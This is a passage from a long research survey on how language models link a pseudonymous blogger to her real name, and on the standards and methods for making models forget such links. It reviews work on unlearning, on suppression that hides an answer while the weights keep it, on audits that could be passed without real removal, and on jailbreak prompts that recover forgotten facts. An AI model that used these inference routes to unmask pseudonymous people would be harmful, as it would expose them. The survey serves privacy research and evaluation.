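Questions that require two steps give the best evidence on the other side. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to link "the performer of Imagine" to John Lennon, and then Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 such questions for *Hopping Too Late* (2024) and tested six open models of up to 70 billion weights. They dropped any question that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since the model might have been guessing.

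The researchers then inserted the vector from the end of the description into an unrelated prompt and had the model explain what it represented. Although the question did not contain the person's name, at least one explanation gave it in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the person described, such as Lennon, first appeared around layer 8 on average and the final answer around layer 17. A model can thus identify a person from a description without any visible reasoning.

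The process often fails because the model runs out of layers. Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66% of the failures by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to complete the process. That figure is an upper limit because they counted a failure as corrected if copying between any pair of layers worked.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found the same kind of step in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering Austin, and the researchers could manipulate that step. The model also used some circuits specific to particular languages and others shared across several languages. The shared circuits were more prominent than in a smaller model.

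Results for individual names are consistent with this. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a 2026 forum post, reports features in layers 4 to 10 of a small Google model that respond to the same entities in different languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the features still affected that wrong answer. Therefore, at least in this model, recognising an entity is partly separate from retrieving a correct fact about it.

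The most direct evidence for a shared representation comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi recorded the vector that a model produces for a name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Shi then took a question that only described the country and replaced the vector at the end of the description with the recorded one. In the early-to-middle layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this swap raised the share of correct answers from 3–6% to 20–26%, which was 60–90% of what the models achieved when the question gave the name. So the later steps of recall can use the same pattern whether it came from a name or from a description.

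The evidence is weaker for descriptions that cover only what something is like or what it does. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects without their names. The models' internal states after each description predicted the right name more strongly than comparable names, for every model and type of description. But one method for reading out the name stayed near chance, and moving the vector from a single position had only a weak effect. The information may be spread over the whole description rather than collected into one pattern. The clues to Varga's identity are more like these descriptions than like "the performer of Imagine", which contains a famous title.

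### Two names for one person

Tests with aliases come closest to Varga's situation. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, a public database, each made up of a person's main name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They asked a model whether both names belonged to the same person. With English questions and names in Latin script, Qwen2.5-7B answered yes for 56% of the matching pairs and no for more than 99% of the non-matching ones. With questions in Marathi and names in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi, it answered yes for only 8.5% of the matching pairs.

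The model's internal states still contained much of the missing information. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these states for names in Latin script and tested it on names in Devanagari. It was right 93% of the time, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, while the model's own answers scored 53%. Adding one constant to the model's score for "yes" raised its accuracy to 88%, so most of the errors came from a threshold for "yes" that was too high.

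A classifier that only compared spellings did as well as the one that scored 93% using internal states, because many aliases resemble the main name, unlike saltmarsh9 and Ines Varga. When the researchers replaced the non-matching pairs with more similar names, the classifier that used internal states scored 91% and the one that used spelling scored 80%. That gap is a better measure than the 93% of what information the internal states contain beyond spelling, though the researchers note that it could also reflect subtler spelling cues or how familiar the names are.

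Gopal and colleagues also located where the judgement happens. When they replaced the vectors at the second name in Qwen's middle layers with vectors from a version of the question that the model had answered correctly, its answers shifted strongly towards yes. Changing the first name had little effect. This is consistent with the model comparing the second name with the first as it reads, so it does not show that either name alone would lead to the other. A model might confirm that saltmarsh9 is Ines Varga when someone suggests it but be unable to produce her name from the pseudonym alone.

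### Joining facts from separate documents

The facts in most of these tests are famous and may have appeared together in one training document. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled that out by inventing facts and putting them in separate documents. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact and usually combined them correctly when allowed to write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance without it.

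Llama 3 8B could answer two-step questions at least some of the time if both facts were in the same training document, or if an invented fact was linked to one the model already knew from pretraining. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, the model could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts like these, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly.

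Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns "Hay" in two different ways. The fact about Russ trains it to produce the word, while the fact about Hay's birthplace trains it to read the word and retrieve something else. Without visible reasoning, the model has to use the first version in place of the second, which may not work. If the model writes the name down, it can then read it, which avoids the problem.

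Shi's experiments support this explanation for links to things the model had already learned about. After fine-tuning on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, the models recalled it at least 97% of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that needed a further step, such as who leads the person's country, compared with 51–54% with their original facts. The words "the country she is a citizen of" still mostly produced the internal pattern for the old country. Replacing only that pattern with the one for the new country roughly doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, to about 55%.

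Both ways of storing a link can therefore exist in the same model. A fact from fine-tuning may do little more than make the model produce a certain word after a certain prompt, while a well-learned fact from pretraining gives the model a representation it can use for other questions. Experiments that fine-tune a model on facts about invented people may create shallower links than pretraining creates for real people.

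Newer models are much better at combining familiar facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that chain unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which someone died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini also answered 34% of the three-step questions. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini sometimes produced reasoning that Greenblatt could not see, which could make its scores much too high.

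For the two later models, Greenblatt added filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information but lets the model do more computation before answering, and it raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts, though Gemini did slightly worse on that set. Varga's half-marathon and beehives are far more obscure than anything in these questions.

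### Naming a city from distances alone

Identifying Varga requires combining the ward, the beehives and the broken wrist, so her case is not a simple chain. *Connecting the Dots* tested this kind of inference in the experiment where GPT-3.5 worked out that City 50337 was Paris.

The researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random numbers. The 25,225 training examples gave distances and compass directions between each renamed city and 500 known ones.

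One distance places City 50337 on a circle around a known city, such as Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third usually determines which point is correct. The examples identify the city only in combination, so "City 50337 is Paris" is a composed identity link, with the number as the pseudonym and "Paris" as the real name.

*Connecting the Dots* reports results from ten rounds of training, each with new numbers. When asked which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. In a choice between a local dish and four dishes from nearby countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. To choose the dish, a model has to work out the country from the number and then the food from the country, so it was using the link and not just reciting it. GPT-4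 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the questions about cities.

These results came from favourable conditions. The researchers chose famous cities because the models were strongly biased towards them. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. Similarly, a model might attribute saltmarsh9's blog to a better-known nurse who writes about hospitals.

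The models also had a strong hint, because every example came with an instruction that the numbers were codes for real cities and that the model had access to the real names. Nothing in Varga's blog indicates that there is a hidden name to find. But "saltmarsh9" appears on every post, just as "City 50337" appeared in every example about Paris, and a constant label may help a model collect the clues. In another task, the researchers removed the labels and had the model learn from the outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions. It identified the pair more often than chance, but performed poorly.

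In 2024 the researchers thought models were unlikely to make such inferences in realistic settings, which would require much more complex reasoning. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 and Greenblatt's results suggest that the ability grows as models improve, although Greenblatt tested chains of well-known facts rather than scattered clues.

A model that is better at inference can still draw false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that five language models fine-tuned on new facts learned to associate concepts and drew conclusions from those associations, even when neither concept caused the other. The same mechanism produced both sound generalisations and false claims. A model that links saltmarsh9 to Varga through bees and a broken wrist could wrongly link the blog to another beekeeping nurse in much the same way.

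### What each picture predicts for removal

If a model has a shared representation of Varga, a developer can intervene in one place. Yamashita and colleagues propose a similar method for making a model forget a person. They retrain the model so that its activity at the last token of the person's name resembles its activity for an invented name. If "saltmarsh9" and the descriptions of Varga lead to the same representation, changing it should affect questions that use any of them, including reversed questions and questions in other languages.

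However, Varga wants the model to stop treating her and saltmarsh9 as one person, and she may not want it to forget her. In a fully shared representation, a developer could not delete that link separately. The developer would have to split the representation in two and decide which facts belong to the nurse and which to the blogger, or else erase both. The change would also have to reach the layers where the model has already merged the labels. Yamashita and colleagues train on the name alone, so the change might not affect answers to a question that describes Varga without naming her.

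If the model stores these links as separate associations, a developer could remove the one from "saltmarsh9" to "Ines Varga" without changing anything else the model has learned. But there would be many associations to find, and any that the developer missed could still lead to her. For *n* labels for one person, there can be n(n − 1) one-way associations. Her name, pseudonym and body of writing give six. Adding a description of her as a beekeeping nurse brings the total to twelve, and every further combination of clues adds more.

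To tell the two pictures apart, a developer could remove the link using only questions that go from the pseudonym to the name. The developer could then ask for the pseudonym given the name, describe Varga without naming her, and repeat the questions in another language. If those answers change too, the model was probably using something shared across the questions. If the model can still make the link, it has other routes to it.

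The evidence so far suggests that models have something close to a shared representation for famous people and places, and looser associations for obscure ones. Varga is probably one of the obscure ones, so a developer should expect to find several associations and need to test each one.

Intervening at the right place in a model does not necessarily remove the information. Gopal and colleagues added a single fixed vector at the second name in Qwen's middle layers, which raised the share of matching Marathi pairs that the model accepted from 6.5% to 33.5%. The vector contained no facts about the people in the test, and much of its effect came from lowering the threshold for accepting a match. A developer could presumably raise the threshold instead. The model would then deny that saltmarsh9 is Ines Varga, even though its weights would still contain all the information connecting them.

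## What would count as removing a link

If a developer raised that threshold, a colleague who asked a chatbot whether Varga writes as saltmarsh9 would get a no. Someone with access to the weights could still find the link. Whether the developer has removed it depends on what removal means, and researchers who work on unlearning use at least four standards:

- Silence: the model stops stating the link.
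- Retraining: the model behaves as if certain documents had never been in its training data.
- Extraction: no test can obtain the link from the weights.
- Derivation: nobody can work out the link from what the model still knows.

A model can meet one of these and fail the others.

### Silence

The easiest standard to test, and the most common, is that the model no longer states the link. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) examined how researchers use the term "machine unlearning" and found that most evaluations treat a model as having forgotten something once it stops producing the expected answer. A developer can achieve that in very different ways: making the answer less probable, scrambling the model's internal activity on the topic, training in a replacement answer, training the model to say "I don't know", or filtering the output without changing the weights. A blanket refusal does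 very well on such a test, although a model that had never seen the data might instead guess or get the answer partly right.

Rewording or translating a question often brings back a suppressed answer. Still, Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression can be enough when a developer only wants to control what users see. Suppression would protect Varga from most curious colleagues.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal methods, which try to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on the weights, from suppression methods, which act on outputs. It warns that treating them as interchangeable causes confusion about whether a developer has complied with the law. Suppression methods mostly target latent information, which a model can produce even if no training document contains it. A composed link is latent information, so suppression may look like the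 only tool available.

### Retraining

The retraining standard compares the changed model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using one word for two goals. They call the first goal untraining, which means reversing the effect of having trained on the particular examples in the forget set. Their formal definition, which they take from earlier work, is

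Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

together with the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Here *D* is the training data, *S* the forget set, *A* the training procedure, *U* the procedure that changes the finished model, and *R* any set of possible weights. The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. When ε and δ are both zero, the changed models have exactly the same distribution as the retrained ones.

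Unlearning in this sense has the broader goal of matching a model that never trained on any example of some concept or behaviour, even though the forget set contains only a sample of those examples. The reference model is then A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every such example in the training data.

A dataset of shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star, illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The original model gets every shape right. After perfect untraining, it still gets the two circles right because it can learn from the many other circles in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

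How much untraining changes a model depends partly on how strongly the model memorised the examples. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score from earlier research:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, trained without x]

A photo of a cat labeled "chair" has a high score, since no model would give that answer without training on it, while an ordinary photo of a cat scores close to zero. If every example in the forget set has a low score and little influence on other answers, perfect untraining leaves the model as it was.

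The forum post "saltmarsh9 is Ines Varga" could be a star or a circle. If it is the model's only source for the link, untraining the post removes the link. But if the model also has the composed link, a retrained model would still name Varga, and so would a perfectly untrained one. Triantafillou and colleagues classify privacy requests from users as untraining, so by the usual definition the developer would have done its job. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to answer if the information is in the remaining data. (They also want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so the two papers use the word in opposite senses.)

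Unlearning in the broader sense is closer to what Varga wants, but it is hard to define for a composed link. For a stated link, S_full would contain every copy and quotation of the forum post. But a developer could break the composed link by deleting either the blog or both the newspaper report and the newsletter, and each choice gives a different reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts for which removing a well-defined part of the data makes sense, and a composed link may not be such a concept.

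For a writing link, however, the retraining standard can be demanding. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from the forget set and can apply to new material. Recognising the author of a new, unsigned complaint is one such ability. If Varga asked a developer to untrain her whole blog, the model would have to stop reciting her posts and also be no better at recognising her writing than a model that had never been trained on them.

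Other definitions use a different hypothetical past. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes one, deletion-as-control, which compares the real world with a world where a person never contributed her data but everyone else behaves as if she had. In that world, Varga's blog is missing from the training data, but her former friend still writes the forum post.

Developers can rarely check any of this directly. Qiu and colleagues consider full retraining generally infeasible for large language models, and outside auditors usually cannot see the training data. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as retraining a smaller model or using a version saved before the developer added the data, as long as researchers say what the substitute leaves out.

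### Extraction

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a paper on leakage from hidden states, counts information as removed only if nobody can recover it from a model's outputs or its internal representations. It argues mathematically that these depend on different parts of the model, so the last part, which turns internal activity into words, can become insensitive to information that the earlier layers still represent. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found signs of this in image classifiers, where most of 12 unlearning methods left information that researchers could restore by adjusting the model's internal features.

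Nobody can run every possible test, so a claim that a link has been removed can only mean that the tests someone tried failed to recover it. A narrow set of tests can be badly misleading. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained text-and-image models on 60 invented people, then used several unlearning methods to make them forget five. After one method, three sizes of the same model named a forgotten person's attributes only 4–40% of the time, but still identified the person from an attribute 60–100% of the time. Both ranges cover only person–attribute pairs that the models had answered correctly in both directions before unlearning. In some other models, the attribute was easier to recover than the person.

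Sun and colleagues also gave the models pairs of records and asked whether both belonged to the same person. Before unlearning, the smallest model answered yes to 43% of the matching pairs for the people it was meant to forget. After unlearning with three versions of one method, it answered yes to 70–93%, even though it answered fewer questions about those people. The researchers interpret this as a greater risk of linking someone's records. But every pair in the test was a match, and the model also answered yes more often for the people it was meant to retain information about (54–74%, up from 34%), so it may have become more likely to answer yes to any pair. A test of whether a model links saltmarsh9 to Varga should therefore also include nurses who are not saltmarsh9.

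Tests can also make a removed link appear to remain. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests put so much new information into a model that they may reteach it what it had forgotten. This is a particular concern for tests that train the model further. Even a prompt that lists Varga's ward, her bees and her broken wrist may supply the link instead of revealing it. A useful control is to run the same test on a model that never had the link.

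Varga could not run most of these tests herself if the developer kept the weights private, so she would need evidence from the developer. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an audit that measures how much less probability the changed model assigns to a person's data than the original did, and compares this with the change for data the developer kept. They tested how well 11 unlearning methods provided this kind of evidence, made the model forget the data, preserved its abilities, and kept outsiders from detecting that someone had asked for a deletion, and no method did well on all four.

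The audit shows that the developer changed something, but not that the information is gone. In the fix that Tiwary and colleagues propose, the original model still drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft to which the changed model assigns a much lower probability than the original does. Such a system could pass the audit and reveal nothing about Varga while the original weights, with the link intact, remained on the developer's servers.

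### Derivation

Even if a model cannot name Varga, someone could ask it which nurses at the hospital keep bees, ask what saltmarsh9 writes about, and put the answers together. The derivation standard covers this case. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines the standard precisely and calls it deep unlearning.

They represent what a model knows as a graph. People and things are points, and each fact is a labelled line between two points, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). Rules add new facts. If Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is also Xavier, then by one of their rules Wyatt is Camila's child. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) is the set of facts *K* plus everything that the rules *R* let someone derive from it, directly or in several steps. Deleting a set of facts *U* deeply unlearns a target fact *k* if

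k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

so that no chain of rules leads back to *k*. The set is minimal if every fact in it is needed, meaning that restoring any one of them would make the target derivable again. There may be several minimal sets. To hide that Wyatt is Camila's child, a developer could delete the target and Camila's marriage, or the target and Wyatt's father.

Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model has kept. A perfect method would score 1 on both. If recall is below 1, someone can still derive the target, because blocking every derivation requires deleting at least one whole minimal set.

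The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules about families, and fine-tuned four small models on the facts. They then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Removing only the target fact was easy and did little damage. Deep unlearning could require deleting more than ten facts, and no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best average accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for Llama 2 7B. The model therefore lost nearly a quarter of its other facts about these people to forget one relationship, and a recall of 0.8 could still leave that relationship derivable. Accuracy fell more on family facts than on biographical ones, probably because family facts were closer to the target.

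Family rules are always true, but most clues to a person's identity only make a conclusion more likely. Models can also be unsure of the facts themselves. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which shares its main title with the paper on hidden states, allow for both. They attach a confidence score to each fact and count a target as unlearned if

f(G, e) ≤ γ

where *G* is the graph of what the model still knows, *e* is the target fact, *f* is a judge's rating of how strongly the graph supports the target, and γ is the highest rating the developer will accept.

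They chose 200 facts that each of two models already knew, taken from a large database built mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts up to three steps away and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target fact from these related facts alone. Its ratings of 50 cases correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. They sometimes differed because the students missed routes through large graphs of related facts or because o4-mini missed inferences that took several steps.

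The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in the rating, so a score of 1 means the judge could no longer infer any of the targets. In most cases, counting the related facts lowered the score by at least 20% compared with checking the target alone. In one case, a model no longer confidently identified an architecture firm as the designer of Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to a property company and that company to the building, and the judge inferred from those links that the firm had designed it.

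High scores came with heavy damage to the model's other knowledge. One method scored 0.90 on Llama 3 8B, but it changed the model's answers to more than 80% of questions about neighbouring facts that had no bearing on the target. Among the settings that preserved at least 80% of those answers, the best score was 0.585. Wei and colleagues also found that low-confidence facts in the model helped the judge. In Varga's case, a model that only weakly associates her with beekeeping could still expose her.

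In a follow-up, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing the deletions more carefully would help. They searched two newer models for chains of facts leading to each target, then calculated the minimum set of deletions that would break every chain they had found. The targets were the 100 facts about Harry Potter characters with the most supporting chains. The table shows the results for one of their five unlearning algorithms. The chain score is 1 if every supporting chain is broken, and the last column gives the share of nearby, unrelated questions for which the model's answer stayed the same.

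| Model | Facts deleted | Chain score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.58 | 84% |

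Deleting the set of facts with the smallest estimated loss worked well on Qwen and much less well on Gemma. The method can only break chains that the search finds, and in Gemma the search found about half as many valid chains as the researchers' reference graph contained. The method also uses the model's confidence in a fact to estimate the loss from deleting it, so it would count deleting an obscure fact about Varga as a small loss, however much the fact mattered to her or anyone else.

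### Forty nurses

To see how the standards differ for Varga, suppose her hospital has 40 nurses. Six work nights, and Varga is the only one of those six who keeps bees. The model has stored these facts, along with the blog's information that saltmarsh9 is a nurse at the hospital who works nights and keeps bees. The developer deletes one fact at a time, starting with the stated link.

| Deleted so far | Nurses who still fit | Chance of naming Varga | True and harmless knowledge lost |
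|---|---|---|---|
| "saltmarsh9 is Ines Varga" | 1 | Certain | None |
| Also that saltmarsh9 keeps bees | 6 | 1 in 6 | What the blog says about beekeeping |
| Also that saltmarsh9 works nights | 40 | 1 in 40 | What the blog says about night work |

Deleting the stated link achieves nothing by the derivation standard, because the composed link still points to Varga alone. The next two deletions help, but they remove things Varga never objected to and her readers may value. A model that no longer knew that saltmarsh9 works nights could not sensibly discuss her posts on night staffing. The order of the deletions also matters, because if none of the day nurses keeps bees, deleting only the night shifts would leave Varga as the one nurse who fits.

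The developer could instead delete facts about Varga and leave the blog alone. If the developer deleted the fact that Varga keeps bees, the model would lose a harmless detail from the beekeepers' newsletter. But this reduces the chance to 1 in 6 only if the model has no information about whether the other five night nurses keep bees. If it has information that they don't, Varga is still the only candidate. Elimination of this kind is one of six reasoning routes to unlearned facts tested in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which also tests a route through aliases. Similarly, deleting Varga's night shifts would not make all 40 nurses equally likely if the model still had the information that 34 of them work days. To protect Varga, the developer would also have to delete accurate information about those colleagues' shifts.

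The odds also hold only if the model has no other reason to favor one nurse. If Varga appears on the web more than her colleagues, the model might give her twice the probability of each of the other five night nurses, which would raise her chance of being named from 1 in 6 to 2 in 7. The wrist she broke in the half-marathon could also identify her even after the bees and the night shifts were deleted. And if the model could match the blog's style to a letter she had signed, none of these deletions would remove that link.

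### Scoring removal

Because a guess can be right by luck, a score for removal should compare the model with one that never had the link. Let p₀ be the chance that the model names the right person before the change, p₁ the chance afterwards, and p_ref the chance for the reference model. One possible score is

removal = (p₀ − p₁) / (p₀ − p_ref)

The score is 0 if the change had no effect and 1 if the changed model does no better than the reference model. It adapts the memorisation score, which also compares the chance of a right answer with and without something in the training data. Suppose the model always named Varga before the change, and the reference model names her 1 time in 6. If the changed model names her 1 time in 4, the score is 0.75 / 0.83, or 0.9. If it never names her, the score is 1.2. A score above 1 is a warning sign, because people can tell that something is being hidden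 if the model will guess any night nurse except Varga.

The score depends on the reference model's training data. A reference model trained without the forum post but with every other clue would name Varga each time. Then p₀ and p_ref are both 1 and the score is undefined, which makes sense because deleting the post could not have helped. Anyone who reports the score should therefore say what was left out of the reference model's training data and also give p₁, which determines how exposed Varga is.

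A tester should measure these chances with many wordings, in both directions and at high reasoning effort, and count refusals separately. To get around refusals, the tester could make the model choose among the six night nurses or score their names by Staufer's method.

For large commercial models, nobody outside the developer can build the reference model. Researchers could instead fine-tune two copies of an open model on text about invented bloggers, including the links in only one copy's training data. They could then try to remove the links from that copy and compare it with the other. Links learned in fine-tuning may be shallower than links learned in pretraining, so a method that works on invented bloggers could still fail for a real one.

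### The parallel in European law

European law has a case about cutting a link while leaving the information in place. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a complaint by Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction to recover his social security debts. The court ruled that a search engine can be obliged to remove such pages from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published them lawfully and keeps them online. The ruling applied the silence standard only to searches for his name, since the notices stayed on the newspaper's site and people could still find them using other search terms.

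The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set a stricter test for language models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This resembles the extraction standard with a limit on the effort involved. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the developer to erase the data or even the model. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that whether data under a pseudonym are personal data can depend on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. By that reasoning, Varga's posts might not be personal data for a reader who has no means of identifying her, but they could become so once that reader has a model that can name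 her.

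## What unlearning a person leaves behind

If a regulator ordered the developer to make its model forget Varga, the developer would probably write a few hundred questions and answers about her and train the model not to give those answers. Most unlearning methods work roughly like this, but they differ in what they push the model towards and which weights they change.

### Training against an answer

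Ordinary training makes correct answers more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. It minimises

L_GA = mean over the forget set of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. If *x* is "What is saltmarsh9's real name?" and *y* is "Ines Varga", each training step makes the name less probable.

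However, a logarithm has no lowest value. Cutting the name's probability from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the updates to the weights need not shrink after the model has stopped giving the answer. Training therefore keeps changing the weights and soon damages the model's other abilities. In the paper's tests, performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model answered a question about an invented author's parents by repeating the word "always", and received a perfect score on the standard measures of forgetting.

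Gradient difference tries to limit the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA + λ · mean over the retain set of −log p(y | x)

λ sets the weight of the retain set. In Varga's case, the retain set might contain questions about her colleagues and about other nurses who blog. Some versions replace the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on the retain set. Li and colleagues note that the gradient-ascent term still tends to dominate.

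Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, comes from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), with r = p(y | x) / p_orig(y | x)

where p_orig is the original model's probability for the same answer and β is a setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its slope shows how hard NPO pushes on each example, as a multiple of the push from gradient ascent:

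w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Both *r* and *w* start at 1, so the two methods begin the same way. By the time "Ines Varga" is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, *w* has dropped to 0.18 with β = 1 and continues to shrink, but it is still 0.89 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Removing 10% of the authors was difficult with earlier methods, while NPO gave reasonable results for 50% or more.

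### Answers that return in other words

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others. Li and colleagues argue that much of the increase goes to answers that were already likely, which are often paraphrases of the forgotten one. They call this the squeezing effect. In one case, they used NPO to try to make a small Llama model forget that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English. Afterward, the model still answered "She mainly writes in English," even though the probability score of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06. The overlap between the model's answer and the original, measured by ROUGE-L (a score based on shared word sequences), had also fallen, from 1.00 to 0.20.

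A name has fewer paraphrases than a sentence, but "a dialysis nurse called Varga" would expose Ines Varga just as well as her full name. To address this, Li and colleagues train against the model's own most confident answers as well as those in the forget set. This should catch many rewordings, at least for the questions the developer thought to ask.

Behaviour can survive in a similar way. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" to mean a way of behaving, such as being sycophantic or impolite. It bears on whether a model could still write as saltmarsh9, though it doesn't study forgetting a person or test links or facts. After NPO training on impolite replies, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced much less of the reference replies, with one extraction score falling from 0.219 to 0.042. Its score for dropping the impolite behaviour rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because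 it went on writing other rude replies. With gradient ascent, the model scored 73.7, but its replies scored only 1.1 out of 100 for quality. By analogy, a developer who put all of Varga's posts in the forget set might stop the model from reciting them and still leave it able to write new ones.

### Making a name unfamiliar

The method from Yamashita and colleagues works on the model's internal activity and ignores its answers. It uses the features that respond to known names and those that respond to invented ones. For each layer, it minimises

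L = sum over known-name features of max(z_j + c, 0) + sum over unknown-name features of max(c − z_j, 0)

where z_j is the signal going into feature *j* at the last token of the person's name and *c* is a margin, which they set to 1. The first sum reaches zero when every known-name feature is at or below −1. The second reaches zero when every unknown-name feature is at or above 1. Training therefore has a natural stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks. The researchers gave the model only the name, with no sentence around it, and updated one randomly chosen layer at a time because training all of them together was unstable.

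Tests of the method covered 100 famous people, and each run stopped before accuracy on other people had dropped by more than 10%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on facts about the people it was meant to forget fell from 81.1% to 46.8%. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered it only to 65.5% and 69.3% at best. On Gemma 2 9B, the method lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 57.1%. These are clear improvements, but both models still answered about half of the questions correctly. Llama also answered 56.3% of questions that used jailbreak prompts, compared with 37.9% of plain ones.

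A second experiment shows more about what stays in the weights. The researchers kept training on 20 people until the model answered none of the questions about them or training reached 200 rounds. They then used Geva and colleagues' measure, which takes the 50 words most strongly associated with a name and calculates the share that come from texts about that person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged. The model had stopped giving the answers, but the name still brought up the same information internally. The new method reduced the share substantially, especially in the middle and later layers.

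All of these tests measure whether the model can recall facts about a named person. Applying the method to "saltmarsh9" might stop the model from linking the pseudonym to Varga's name, but it would also stop the model from linking the pseudonym to the blog.

### Changing the layers that look facts up

Another approach limits which weights the developer may change. In small models, early MLPs usually supply the facts about a name, and later components extract the one relevant to the prompt. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suspected that standard ways of locating a fact mostly find the later components, because they look for the parts of a model that affect its output. Changing those components could block one way of extracting the fact but leave the fact itself available by another.

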